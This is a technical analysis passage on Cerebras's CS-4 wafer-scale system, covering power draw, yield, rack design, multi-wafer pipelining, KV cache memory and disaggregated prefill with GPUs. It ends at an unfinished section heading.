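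Cerebras calls the converters next to the wafer "AC/DC", which would mean that they turn alternating current into direct current, but this is almost certainly a mistake. In the same post, the company describes power supplies at the front of the rack that take in up to 277 volts of alternating current and put out 54.5 volts of direct current. The power is therefore already direct current when it reaches the wafer's module, and the converters there only need to lower its voltage. ServeTheHome's report from the talk and StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* both call them DC-to-DC converters.

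Sudden changes in current are a separate danger. If 900,000 cores stopped working together, the current would fall by tens of thousands of amperes almost instantly, and the resulting voltage spike could damage the chip. James said the WSE-3 avoids this by giving its cores dummy operations when a workload stops, so power falls gradually. The Turbo presumably needs the same protection, and its swings in current are nearly twice as large.

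### How much power it draws

Cerebras did not disclose the Turbo's power consumption at launch. The available estimates for the old and new hardware don't quite agree:

| Estimate from | What it covers | Total | Per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, August | CS-3 | 23 kW | 23 kW |
| Xie and colleagues, May | WSE-3 | 25 kW | 25 kW |
| ServeTheHome | WSE-3 | about 27 kW | about 27 kW |
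| ServeTheHome | WSE-3 Turbo | about 54 kW | about 54 kW |
| Xie and colleagues, August | CS-4 rack | 125–135 kW | 42–45 kW |
| The Register, in The Next Web | CS-4 rack | 120–140 kW | 40–47 kW |

ServeTheHome's estimate of 54 kilowatts per wafer is the least reliable of these. Its reporter doubled a figure of 27 kilowatts for the WSE-3 because Cerebras had spoken of "twice as much power". Three such wafers would need 162 kilowatts, more than either estimate for the entire rack. A figure of 40 to 47 kilowatts per wafer looks more likely. That includes a share of the power used by the rest of the rack, so the wafer itself must use somewhat less.

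The rack figure from Xie and colleagues is a thermal design power, the amount of heat the cooling system must be able to remove under sustained heavy load, so average consumption may be lower. Comparisons with the CS-3 also slightly favor the new rack, because Cerebras has moved the pumps and heat exchangers out of it, and they still use electricity elsewhere in the building.

If a CS-3 draws 23 kilowatts, a CS-4 wafer uses 1.8 to 2 times as much power to run twice as fast. Xie and colleagues concluded that performance per watt had improved slightly at best, so the faster clock explains very little of the tenfold gain in throughput per watt that Cerebras claims. With ServeTheHome's figure of 27 kilowatts for the CS-3, the CS-4's power is only 1.5 to 1.7 times as high, and performance per watt could be up to 30% better. Power doesn't grow much faster than clock speed in any of these estimates,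 which supports what Cerebras said about voltage.

The heat also has to leave through the same area of silicon. A 25-kilowatt wafer gives off about 54 watts per square centimetre, and a 45-kilowatt wafer about 97, so the new clock speed depends on the water cooling as much as on the converters.

### Can every wafer run this fast?

Spare cores let Cerebras use wafers that have defects. Xie and colleagues say nearly 100% of the wafers TSMC makes for Cerebras are good enough for a production system. But a working wafer can still be too slow, or need too much power at the required speed. Engineers call the share of chips that meet their speed and power targets the parametric yield.

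The speed a chip can reach varies because no two transistors are exactly alike. GPU makers can test each chip separately and sell the slower ones as cheaper models. Cerebras has to get 900,000 cores on one piece of silicon to work together. Suppose they all run at the same clock speed and one core in 100,000 is too slow for the Turbo. A wafer with 970,000 cores would then have about ten slow ones, and the chance of it having none would be around 1 in 16,000.

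Cerebras could treat slow cores like defective ones and replace them with spares. This would easily handle ten slow cores. But transistor speed tends to change gradually across a wafer, so slow cores can form a large patch, which could use up all the spares nearby.

*Cerebras Supernova 2026* (Irrational Analysis, 2026) interprets the doubled clock speed as a sign that parametric yield, the proportion of wafers that meet all their targets, has become much better. The writer, an anonymous investor who owns Cerebras shares, had earlier put this yield at only 20%, an estimate from a financial model adjusted to fit Cerebras's reported profit margins and a rumoured selling price. The doubled clock speed is weak evidence of better yield. Yield may have improved, but it is equally possible that most WSE-3 wafers could always run this fast and only lacked the power, or that Cerebras now picks the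 fastest wafers for the CS-4. Cerebras has not published the proportion of wafers that reach the Turbo's speed.

Cerebras might be able to afford this even if many wafers were too slow. Xie and colleagues estimated in May that TSMC charges around $20,000 for a wafer, while the parts for a CS-3 and its companion memory server cost about $450,000. If half of all wafers were too slow, Cerebras would have to buy two for each one it used, adding $20,000, or about 4%, to the cost of parts. It would also pay for extra testing and for more of the custom masks it orders for each batch to wire around defects. Each slow wafer would cost Cerebras much more if it were discovered only after the converters were fitted, because by the same estimate they cost nearly as much as the wafer.

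## How is the Nexus rack built, and what does its design save?

The CS-3 was a box 16 rack units (about 71 centimetres) tall that held one wafer and the equipment to power and cool it. Nexus separates these jobs. The front half of the rack converts the building's electricity to direct current, and the rear half holds three stacked compute backpacks, each with one wafer.

### Power comes in at the front

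Up to six alternating-current feeds enter at the top of the rack. Conductors down both sides carry the current to the circuit breakers and power supplies. Each backpack has up to 30 supplies, so a full rack has 90, and every supply has its own 30-amp breaker. The supplies convert up to 277 volts AC to 54.5 volts DC. American data centres get 277 volts between one phase of a 480-volt system and neutral, so the rack doesn't need another transformer. The load is even across the grid's three phases, which keeps any one from overloading.

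In its Hot Chips post, Cerebras lists four ways to arrange backup feeds: 5+1, 4+1, 3+1 and 4+2. The first number is how many feeds the rack needs at full load, and the second is how many can fail. All the feeds normally share the load, so if a rack draws 130 kilowatts, six feeds carry about 22 kilowatts each. Under 5+1, each feed must be able to carry 26 kilowatts in case one fails. Under 4+2, each must be able to carry 32.5 kilowatts in case two fail, so the building must provide 50% more feed capacity than the rack uses.

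Cerebras's post does not give a power rating for the supplies. A wafer that draws 45 kilowatts needs 1.5 kilowatts from each of 30 supplies, or 2.25 if a third of them lose their feed. A 30-amp breaker at 277 volts allows about 8 kilowatts, so the breakers, at least, could support a wafer that draws much more power.

The power supplies are air-cooled, so the building still has to remove some heat from the room. If the supplies are 97% efficient, which is plausible for modern equipment, a 130-kilowatt rack releases about 4 kilowatts into the air. The water carries away nearly all the rest.

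### Water and wafers at the rear

In each backpack, the wafer stands upright. Power reaches it from the side facing the front of the rack. A cold plate, which is a metal plate with water running through it, sits on the other side. The modules that connect the wafer to the network sit along its top and bottom edges.

Water arrives through a supply manifold, a large pipe at the side of the rack that all three backpacks share, and leaves through a similar return pipe. Each backpack has a meter that measures the flow and the water's temperature on the way in and out. Together these give the heat the water removes:

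$$P = \dot{m}\,c\,\Delta T$$

Here $\dot{m}$ is the mass of water flowing per second, $c$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (about 4,190 joules), and $\Delta T$ is the rise in temperature. If the water warms by 10 °C, a 45-kilowatt wafer needs about 65 litres a minute, while a 23-kilowatt CS-3 would need 33. An actuator in the backpack adjusts the flow to the cold plate, so each of the three wafers can get the amount it needs from the shared pipes.

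Sensors detect leaks and condensation, which forms when the water is colder than the surrounding air's dew point. They can then put the backpack into a safe state and cut power to its supplies. The other two backpacks have separate supplies, so one leak doesn't have to shut down the whole rack. The layout also keeps the water away from the high-voltage AC equipment at the front.

To replace a backpack, a technician disconnects it from the water pipes, slides it out and plugs in another. The pipes have dry quick-disconnects, couplings with valves that shut as they separate, so nobody has to drain the system first. The manifolds stay in place along the sides, and protective conduits keep the network fibres out of the way.

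Cerebras says a technician can do this without disturbing the rack's shared water or network equipment. Users may still notice an interruption. A large model runs across many wafers, and if one goes offline, the model stops until another wafer takes over its layers. Xie and colleagues say Cerebras is still working on error recovery and on redundancy for whole wafer trays.

*Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip by Doubling Power* (2026), a report from the technology research firm Futurum, warns that the extra power puts more thermal stress on a component "that cannot be swapped when it fails". A technician can swap the wafer, but only along with the whole backpack, so each spare is expensive. A failure takes out a third of the rack's computing power. In a rack of 72 GPUs, one dead GPU takes out about 1.4%, although its neighbours may also have to stop if they were sharing a model with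 it.

### Three times as fast, or six?

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) says Nexus "triples rack-scale performance", while the specifications in Cerebras's press release show a sixfold increase. Both are correct. Cerebras compares a CS-4 rack with a single CS-3, which has one wafer. Three wafers at double speed give

$$\frac{3 \times 2}{1 \times 1} = 6$$

But Cerebras also sold a rack with two CS-3s in it, and against that rack the gain is

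$$\frac{3 \times 2}{2 \times 1} = 3$$

ServeTheHome worked out both figures at launch and called the comparison with the full rack the more generous one to the older hardware. It is also the more useful one for anybody planning a data centre, because it compares one rack with another. (Gear Live's *Cerebras Built a Chip the Size of a Dinner Plate* (2026) gives the threefold figure but explains it as three wafers replacing one, which would make it sixfold.)

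The gain also depends on what one measures:

| CS-4 rack compared with | One CS-3 | A rack of two CS-3s |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| SRAM | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Peak compute and memory bandwidth | 6 times | 3 times |
| Power | 5.4 to 5.9 times | 2.7 to 2.9 times |
| Speed for one user | up to 2 times | up to 2 times |

The power figures are based on estimates by Xie and colleagues. Because performance per watt has barely improved, the denser rack mostly saves floor space. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity could run only about a third as many CS-4 racks as CS-3 racks.

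The new layout accounts for only the 1.5-fold increase in wafers per rack, and the faster clock accounts for the rest of the gain. Putting three wafers in a rack is not entirely new. The CS-1 was 15 units tall, and Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Gets a New Home* noted that three could fit in a tall rack. Powering and cooling three Turbo wafers is harder than fitting them in.

### From days to hours

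According to Cerebras, separating the wafers from the power supplies "reduces deployment time from days to hours". The main change is that a crew can install the front of the rack first and add the backpacks later. The conductors down the sides are already in place, so electricians don't need to run extra power cables inside the rack. They could also connect the feeds and test the power supplies before the wafers arrive, although Cerebras mentions only installing the front early.

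Cerebras did not say when it starts and stops timing the installation. A few hours sounds realistic for plugging three backpacks into a rack that already has power and water, but it would be a much stronger claim if it included the electrical work and plumbing beforehand. If the "days" for the CS-3 include that work and the "hours" for the CS-4 do not, some of the saving is only a change in what Cerebras counts.

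Even so, it could make a real difference at a large site. A hall with 10 megawatts for its machines can power about 77 CS-4 racks. Cerebras gave no exact times, but suppose one crew used to need three days per rack and now needs half a day. Five crews would then finish the hall in about 8 days instead of 46, and the operator could start selling tokens more than five weeks earlier. The operator could also order the racks well in advance and delay paying for the wafers, the more specialised part, until the hall has power.

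All of this helps only once the hall exists. A large data centre typically takes a year or more to build, and a new grid connection can take several years, so saving five weeks at the end cannot make up for a late building. Cerebras had run into this problem before the launch. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* that a lack of data-centre space was reducing the company's margins.

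### Fewer parts and more automation

Cerebras also says the backpack has 50% fewer components than the "prior-generation system" and uses 60% more automated manufacturing. The earlier system is the CS-3, so both figures compare one backpack with one CS-3, each holding a single wafer. Neither is a comparison with GPU racks. (Cerebras's chief system architect, JP Fricker, did criticise those at Hot Chips, where he called the roughly 5,000 cables in an Nvidia Rubin rack "a mess", according to Gear Live.)

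Press reports often overstated the first claim. The Next Web wrote that the whole rack uses half as many components as its predecessor, and Techstrong.it wrote that Cerebras had halved the number "involved in deployment". Cerebras probably added to the confusion, because its launch post applies the 50% figure to the CS-4 in one paragraph and to the backpack in another.

This matters because a CS-3 and a backpack do not do all the same jobs. The backpack gets its direct current from supplies at the front of the rack and its water from pumps elsewhere in the building. If Cerebras counted the equivalent parts in the CS-3 but left them out for the backpack, some of the reduction comes from relocating parts rather than eliminating them. For example, if a CS-3 had 1,000 components, including 300 in its power supplies, pumps and heat exchangers, moving those out would leave 700, and Cerebras would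 need to eliminate only 200 more to reach 500. The real split is unknown, but at least some of the simplification is real, because Cerebras removed the circuit board between the converters and the wafer.

The automation figure is even vaguer, because Cerebras gave no starting point. If machines did 30% of the assembly work on the CS-3, a 60% increase would bring the share to 48%. If they did half, it would rise to 80%. If Cerebras meant 60 percentage points, 30% would become 90%.

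Sean Lie, Cerebras's chief technology officer, discussed AI agents rather than manufacturing in his launch statement. He said that a 30-fold speedup lets these programs, which call a model many times to complete a task, do more than ten times as much reasoning, checking or tool use in the same time.

Fewer parts and more automation should help most in the factory. Futurum says Cerebras has contracted to expand its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026 through Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. With fewer parts, workers have less to assemble and test, and fewer suppliers can hold up a shipment. An automated process is also easier to copy from one factory to another than skilled handwork. But Cerebras still has to wait months for TSMC to make the wafers, however quickly the factories can put them into backpacks.

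Xie and colleagues expect the savings from simpler assembly to offset the cost of the additional power and cooling equipment, leaving the cost of parts per wafer about the same as for the CS-3. Cerebras would then get twice the peak performance for about the same spending on parts. The company has not published a price, so it is unclear how much of that gain customers will see.

### What the building has to provide

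A CS-4 rack needs clean water at a suitable temperature and pressure. The rack has no pumps or heat exchangers, so the building must provide them. Operators usually install them in separate units that serve several racks and pass the heat to a larger cooling system outside. Sharing this equipment saves space, but a pump failure can affect many wafers at once, so the operator needs backup pumps.

Many older data centres were designed for air-cooled racks that draw around 10 kilowatts, and a CS-4 draws more than ten times that. These buildings would need new pipes and heavier wiring, which could take far longer to install than the racks.

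New AI data centres should have less trouble powering and cooling a CS-4 if they are designed for the latest racks from AMD and Nvidia, which Futurum puts at 240 to 250 kilowatts, nearly twice as much as a CS-4. However, a 10-megawatt hall could hold about 41 of the AMD or Nvidia racks but would need about 77 CS-4s to use the same power, with more floor space and more water and electrical connections.

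### Keeping the rack for later wafers

Cerebras plans to use Nexus for the CS-5 and CS-6 as well. An operator could remove the CS-4 backpacks and plug in newer ones, keeping the frame, power supplies and pipes. Cerebras says it designed Nexus together with its next-generation processor, which makes the upgrade plan more believable than a general promise of compatibility. Xie and colleagues also expect the rack to carry over without major mechanical changes.

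Replacing the backpack, however, means buying most of the specialised hardware again, because it contains the wafer, the converters next to it, the cold plate and the control electronics. The clearest exception is the network modules, which operators can upgrade separately.

Power could also limit reuse. If a later wafer drew 60 kilowatts instead of the CS-4's 43, the power supplies might be adequate, but a hall already using all its electricity could run only 72% as many wafers. The operator would have to leave the remaining slots empty or find more power. Each new wafer would also need about 40% more cooling water, unless the operator let the water get hotter, and the existing pipes and pumps might not be able to deliver that much.

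An upgrade also removes wafers that still work. An operator with spare space and electricity can earn more by buying extra racks and running both generations side by side. Swapping backpacks makes most sense in a hall that is already full, where the operator can replace older wafers with faster ones without waiting for a new building.

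## How does a model too large for one wafer run on many?

A wafer's 44 gigabytes of SRAM can hold at most 22 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 88 billion at 4 bits. When Cerebras opened its inference service in 2024, it could run a model with 20 billion parameters on one CS-3 but needed at least four for 70 billion. Many models that customers now want are far larger. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes and would require 12 wafers. Futurum concluded that the CS-4 depends heavily on the links between wafers because memory per wafer is unchanged.

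### Passing a token from wafer to wafer

Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism, which means that each wafer holds a block of consecutive layers. Lie (2024), in *Wafer-Scale AI*, a Hot Chips talk about the CS-3, took Llama 3.1 70B as his example. This model has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so Cerebras put 20 layers on each of four wafers. The weights stay where they are, and each new token goes through these steps:

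1. The first wafer turns the latest token into an activation, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and runs it through layers 1 to 20. Each layer has its own region of the wafer, next to the region for the following layer.
2. The first wafer sends the result to the second, which runs layers 21 to 40. The third and fourth wafers do the same with their layers.
3. After layer 80, the system picks the next token and sends it back to the first wafer, where the cycle starts again.

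Each wafer also stores the KV cache for its own layers, so only the activation has to move between wafers. In Llama 3.1 70B, an activation is 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. The CS-3's external connection, at 150 gigabytes per second, can send that in about 0.1 microseconds. Sending one wafer's 35 gigabytes of weights over the same connection would take almost a quarter of a second, about 100 times as long as the CS-3 needed to produce a token.

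With so little data to send, nearly all of the transfer time is a fixed delay, which was up to 5 microseconds per hop on the CS-3. Lie counted four hops per token and said they added less than 1% to the response time. That is consistent with the 450 tokens per second he reported, since each token takes about 2,200 microseconds at that speed and four hops take up to 20.

The University of Virginia's *Pipeline Parallelism (Inter-Layer)*, a teaching page about GPUs, lists added latency as the disadvantage of the pipeline method Cerebras uses. But splitting every layer across several wafers, as GPU operators do across chips, would save little time reading weights, and the extra messages would probably take longer than the time saved.

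### Why a layer's experts stay on one wafer

Mixture-of-experts models can also be divided by expert. In this method, called expert parallelism and common on GPU clusters, each device holds some of the experts in a layer. The system sends a token's activation to the devices with the chosen experts, collects the results, and repeats this in every such layer. According to *MoEntwine* (2025), a paper on running these models on wafer-scale chips, the two exchanges can take up to 2.4 times as long as the computation. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, so a few devices can have too much work while the rest wait.

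Cerebras keeps a layer's router and all its experts on the same wafer, so the exchanges between them use the wafer's internal network, which has about 180,000 times the bandwidth of a Turbo wafer's external connection. Cerebras argues that this arrangement matters more as models get larger and use more experts, because the heavy traffic stays on the wafer and the traffic between wafers is mostly activations.

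Xie and colleagues describe the same arrangement as a limitation, saying that the delay and bandwidth of the links rule out expert parallelism across wafers and leave pipelining as the only viable choice. A rough count supports them. If a trillion-parameter model has 60 layers on 12 wafers, each token makes 12 hops with pipelining, but would need two exchanges per layer, or 120, with expert parallelism. At 3 microseconds per hop or exchange, pipelining adds 0.04 milliseconds per token and expert parallelism would add 0.36.

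But pipelining reduces speed very little at this size, so it hardly matters to a single user that the alternatives are worse. It matters more to operators, who have fewer ways to adapt to different mixes of users than they would with GPUs.

### Two ways to connect the wafers

Xie and colleagues describe the wafer's I/O module as an upgraded FPGA card. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and this one converts the wafer's own signals into standard Ethernet. The Turbo's 2.4 terabits per second equals 300 gigabytes per second, compared with the 900 gigabytes per second that Xie and colleagues give for a single Nvidia Blackwell GPU.

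The module has two modes. The first uses Ethernet switches and the RoCE v2 standard, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory without a host processor handling every message. In this mode, any wafer can communicate with any other wafer and with other companies' chips, which Cerebras wants to use for prefill. Xie and colleagues put the delay at about 3 microseconds.

In the second mode, Direct Wafer Links, cables connect the wafers in a chain without a switch, both within a rack and between racks. Cerebras says this reduces the delay to as little as 2 microseconds. A chain suits a pipeline well, because each wafer sends its results to the next one. The drawback is probably flexibility. If a wafer fails, a switch can direct traffic to a spare anywhere on the network, while a chain has a gap in it. (Xie and colleagues infer that the FPGAs can forward data through other wafers,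 which might help.)

Cerebras's specification table lists a latency of 5 microseconds for the CS-3 and 2 for the CS-4, but the CS-3 figure is for a switched network and the CS-4 figure is for a direct link. With switches in both cases, latency falls from 5 microseconds to about 3. Xie and colleagues call this improvement modest and note that many competitors now quote switch delays in nanoseconds.

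Adding off-wafer bandwidth is difficult because all 84 dies on a wafer have to be identical. Xie and colleagues explain that to put more connection circuits at the edge, Cerebras would have to print them on every die. Most would end up in the middle of the wafer, where they could not connect to the outside and would take space from cores and obstruct the internal network. Cerebras has told them that language models don't need more bandwidth. This is believable for decode, since Lie said Llama 3.1 70B used less than a tenth of what the CS-3 had. It is less believable for moving KV caches on and off the wafer, because a cache can be a million times the size of an activation.

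### Can a 10-trillion-parameter model run at 1,000 tokens per second?

The speed that Cerebras extrapolated for models with over 10 trillion parameters, more than 1,000 tokens per second, allows each token at most 1 millisecond. If the model has $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each and a wafer has $M$ bytes of memory, the time spent on hops is about

$$t_{\text{links}} = \frac{P\,b}{8M} \times t_{\text{hop}}$$

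The fraction is the number of wafers needed to hold the weights, and a token has to make about one hop per wafer. For 10 trillion parameters:

| Bits per weight | Wafers | Direct links (2 µs) | Switches (3 µs) | CS-3 (5 µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 114 | 0.23 ms | 0.34 ms | 0.57 ms |
| 8 | about 227 | 0.45 ms | 0.68 ms | 1.14 ms |

So the link delays alone do not rule out the claim. With 4-bit weights and direct links, they take up less than a quarter of the time allowed. Cerebras needed shorter delays because, with 8-bit weights and the CS-3's 5-microsecond delay, transit would use up the whole millisecond allowed for each token and leave no time for arithmetic. Even the 4-bit version would need 114 wafers in 38 racks, drawing about 5 megawatts.

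The wafer counts are minimums because they leave no room for programs or KV caches. Cerebras's four-wafer version of Llama 3.1 70B stored 35 gigabytes of weights per wafer. At that density, the 4-bit, 10-trillion-parameter model would need 143 wafers, and the hops would take 0.29 milliseconds. MeshRT spread the 65 gigabytes of gpt-oss-120b over eight wafers, or about 8 gigabytes per wafer. At that lower density, the 10-trillion-parameter model would need around 615 wafers, and the hops would take 1.2 milliseconds. Cerebras's production software presumably packs models more tightly than research software, but the company has not published a figure for a model of this size.

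A single layer might also be too big for a wafer. If the model had 80 layers, like Llama 3.1 70B, each would take about 62 gigabytes at 4 bits. Cerebras would then have to divide a layer's experts between wafers, which Xie and colleagues say it has not yet needed to do. It could probably still run the model as a chain, with one wafer computing its share of the chosen experts and passing the partial result to the next. That would keep the number of hops the same, but nobody has tested this arrangement in public.

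The largest omission is the time each wafer spends computing. The best public evidence comes from Kimi K2.6 on CS-3 systems. Cerebras (2026) reported in May that Artificial Analysis had measured 981 tokens per second, or 1.02 milliseconds per token. Twelve hops at 5 microseconds each take only 0.06 milliseconds per pass through the model. Most of the time therefore goes on work inside the wafers, and a larger model is likely to need more time for that work.

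Cerebras also used speculative decoding for Kimi but did not say how many tokens each pass produced. If the average was three, each pass took about 3.06 milliseconds, including 3.0 inside the wafers. The Turbo's doubled clock might cut the time inside the wafers to 1.5 milliseconds. If a model with ten times as many parameters needed twice as much time inside the wafers as Kimi, a pass on the Turbo would take 3.0 milliseconds plus 0.23 for the hops, which gives about 930 tokens per second. If it needed only one and a half times as much, the speed would be around 1,200 tokens per second.

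These numbers depend on two guesses, but they suggest that Cerebras's claim is near the limit of what the hardware could do. The claim is plausible for a 4-bit model with good speculative decoding, but harder to believe for an 8-bit model or one without a good draft model.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, the fastest publicly known example of a leading commercial model on this hardware. Cerebras (2026) explained that it splits the model at layer boundaries across several CS-3s and passes activations from one to the next, with the same weights and precision as on OpenAI's standard service. This is good evidence that the method works for a frontier model, but neither company has disclosed the model's size or the number of wafers, so outsiders can't use this result to predict the speed of a larger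 model.

In August, Cerebras said in a press release that the CS-4 could support models with more than 50 trillion parameters, but it gave no speed. By late November, it was promising more than 1,000 tokens per second at that size on its product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*. At 4 bits, such a model needs at least 568 wafers, which would fill 190 racks and draw about 25 megawatts. The hops alone would take 1.14 milliseconds, so the system would have to produce more than one token per pass to reach 1,000 tokens per second.

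With three tokens per pass, about 1.9 milliseconds would remain for all the work inside the wafers. Kimi, a model one-fiftieth the size, would need 1.5 milliseconds on a CS-4 under the same assumptions. The claim looks unlikely on present evidence, though a model designed for wafers, with few but very wide layers, might conceivably finish in time.

### Keeping the wafers busy fills their memory

When one person uses a pipeline alone, only one wafer works at a time, so in a pipeline of 114 wafers, the other 113 would be idle. As on a single wafer, operators can fill this idle time with other users' requests, at least one per wafer and ideally one per layer, which barely slows anyone down.

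Serving many users at once requires memory for all their KV caches. After loading Llama 3.1 70B, four wafers have 36 gigabytes left, enough for about 110,000 tokens at 320 kibibytes each. A single conversation at the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens would not fit. With 80 users, one for each layer, each could have fewer than 1,400 tokens, or two to three pages of text.

Each additional wafer adds space for cache, but also adds a hop and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Xie and colleagues argue that adding wafers for cache contradicts the purpose of the wafer, which is to run very fast with few users at a time. Their argument is stronger on cost than on speed, because twenty extra wafers with direct links add only 0.04 milliseconds per token, but the operator has to buy and power all of them.

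Newer models reduce the problem by compressing the cache. One is DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters and a maximum context of a million tokens. Xie and colleagues estimate that it needs at least about 20 wafer systems, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill 19 wafers, so 20 systems would leave little room for cached conversations. The additional 20 systems would provide 880 gigabytes, or about 3.4 gigabytes per request.

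They put the cost of the larger setup at more than $20 million and its power at 1 megawatt "before you can get a forward pass". This is a bit unfair, since a forward pass needs only about half the wafers, and the rest are there to serve more people. But 1 megawatt is roughly what 40 CS-3s draw, and 40 wafers in CS-4 racks would need about 1.7 megawatts, although they would also produce tokens faster.

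The amount of cache an operator needs depends on the length of a typical request. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Almost half were longer than 128,000 tokens, the limit on Cerebras's public service in May. Cerebras had planned for an average of 64,000, which the analysts think was low because that limit excluded longer requests. The sample covers only coding agents, which read many files, so it probably overstates the length of ordinary chats. But coding customers have also been the most willing to pay for speed.

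Some of the cache can be stored off the wafers. By the same analysts' account, each CS-3 has a companion server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, more than 100 times what the wafer has, but the connection between them is the bottleneck. The cache for one 131,072-token conversation with Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 43 gigabytes, or 10.7 on each of four wafers. Even at the CS-4's doubled bandwidth, loading it takes about 36 milliseconds, long enough for a fast model to generate dozens of tokens. That delay is acceptable once, when a user returns to a conversation, but far too long to repeat for every token, so the caches for active conversations have to stay on the wafers.

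An operator can also save memory by limiting the length of conversations. Shortly after the CS-4 launch, Xie and colleagues predicted that OpenAI would do this for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras, with a context of 256,000 tokens instead of a million. Eight days later, Cerebras wrote that the model had the same "context configuration" as on OpenAI's standard service. If that includes the maximum length, the prediction was wrong, and OpenAI is paying for many wafers to hold long conversations.

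GPU systems have far more memory for the same money. Xie and colleagues calculated in May that 24 CS-3s cost about as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. The 24 wafers have about 1 terabyte of SRAM in total, while each GPU rack has 20 terabytes of HBM. A single rack loaded with DeepSeek V4 Pro still has over 19 terabytes left for KV caches. In the longer term, Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on the wafer in the CS-6, which would let each machine hold more of the model and more of its users' KV caches.

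## Why pair the CS-4 with chips from AMD, Amazon and Nvidia?

Cerebras's wafers are very good at decode (generating the answer) but much weaker at prefill (processing the prompt). Disaggregated inference runs prefill on GPUs or similar chips and decode on the wafers. Cerebras built the CS-4 with this split in mind, and between March and December 2026 it announced partnerships with Amazon, AMD and Nvidia. By early December, every working system the companies had described still used the older CS-3.

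### Why GPUs are better at reading prompts

A Rubin GPU must do about 1,800 operations for each byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, and one token requires only about 4 per byte of weights. The tokens in a prompt share each read of the weights, so a prompt of 450 tokens is enough to reach 1,800. Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens at once, because each expert processes only some of them. In gpt-oss-120b, an expert receives one token in 32 on average, so reaching 1,800 takes a batch of about 14,400 tokens.

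A wafer's cores can reach their arithmetic limit on a single token, so a long prompt only gives them more work. In the MeshRT tests, 160 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs processed gpt-oss-120b prompts about 22 times as fast as eight CS-3s with the same total rated power.

Peak arithmetic speed explains little of that 22-fold gap. An H200 is rated at about 1 petaflop for 16-bit numbers, so 160 of them total about 160 petaflops, compared with roughly 125 for eight CS-3s. Most of the gap must come from how much of its peak speed each system reaches in practice, so better software could make wafers more competitive in prefill.

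Separating the phases can help even when both run on the same kind of chip, because a long new prompt no longer interrupts answers to other users. AWS's *Disaggregated Inference*, a guide to Amazon's own AI chips, explains that operators can then decode larger batches and still meet their response-time targets. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) cites DistServe, a 2024 study in which separation helped a service meet its targets for both the first token and later tokens.

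### Following one request

Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras Launches Disaggregated Inference*, describes the software that connects the two kinds of hardware. A request goes through four steps:

1. A routing program receives the prompt and chooses a group of GPUs and a group of wafers with room for it.
2. The GPUs run the whole prompt through the model, using standard open-source software such as vLLM or SGLang. This produces the KV cache.
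3. A program called KV Portal sends the cache to the wafers by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which writes straight into the other machine's memory.
4. The wafers decode the answer one token at a time, adding each new token's results to the cache.

The size of the cache in step 3 depends on the model and the length of the prompt:

$$\text{KV cache in bytes} = 2 \times L \times h \times d \times b \times T$$

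Here $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of key-value heads per layer (parts of the attention mechanism that store separate results), $d$ the count of numbers per head, $b$ the bytes per number and $T$ the number of tokens. The formula multiplies by 2 because the model stores both a key and a value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, each token needs 327,680 bytes. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, close to the median coding request in the SemiAnalysis sample, therefore needs 32.8 gigabytes.

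Cerebras gives a CS-4 rack 7.2 terabits per second of external bandwidth, or 300 gigabytes per second for each of its three wafers. If four wafers hold the model, each receives a quarter of the cache:

$$t = \frac{32.8\ \text{GB} / 4}{300\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 27\ \text{milliseconds}$$

On CS-3s it would take 55 milliseconds. Both figures assume the GPUs can send data as fast as the wafers can receive it. With 800-gigabit network cards, twelve GPUs would have to send at once, and a single card would need a third of a second to send the data. vLLM's *Next-Level Inference* warns that this transfer can become a new bottleneck.

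The 27-millisecond transfer is short compared with the prefill. Processing 100,000 tokens with this model takes about 27 quadrillion operations, so GPUs that sustain 10 petaflops would need 2.7 seconds. The transfer can also start before prefill ends. Luu's *Disaggregated Inference, Part 2* describes layer-wise streaming, in which the GPUs send each layer's part of the cache while they work on later layers. In the best case, the GPUs have only the last layer's part left to send when prefill ends, and that takes about 1.4 milliseconds.

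For long prompts, prefill limits how much a faster decoder can help. Suppose the wafers generate 1,000 tokens per second and GPUs would generate 100. A 1,000-token answer to this prompt would take 3.7 seconds with the combined system and 12.7 seconds with GPUs alone. Decode is ten times as fast, but the user gets the full answer only 3.4 times as fast. The operator could shorten prefill by using more GPUs for it.

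Coding agents are harder to serve this way because they call the model repeatedly with mostly the same text. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 tokens are new and the GPUs have kept the rest of the cache, prefill takes about 80 milliseconds. Sending the whole cache still takes 27 milliseconds, about a quarter of the combined time. The wafers could keep the old cache and receive only the new part, but the old cache would occupy 32 gigabytes of scarce SRAM while the agent runs a test or reads a file.

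Splitting prefill from decode can make a service slower. Modular, which makes inference software, saw performance fall by 20 to 30% in its own tests when the workload was too small or the GPUs were poorly tuned for the method. It says prefill often runs better on the decode hardware when prompts are short or most of the cache is already there.

### What the partnerships had delivered by December 2026

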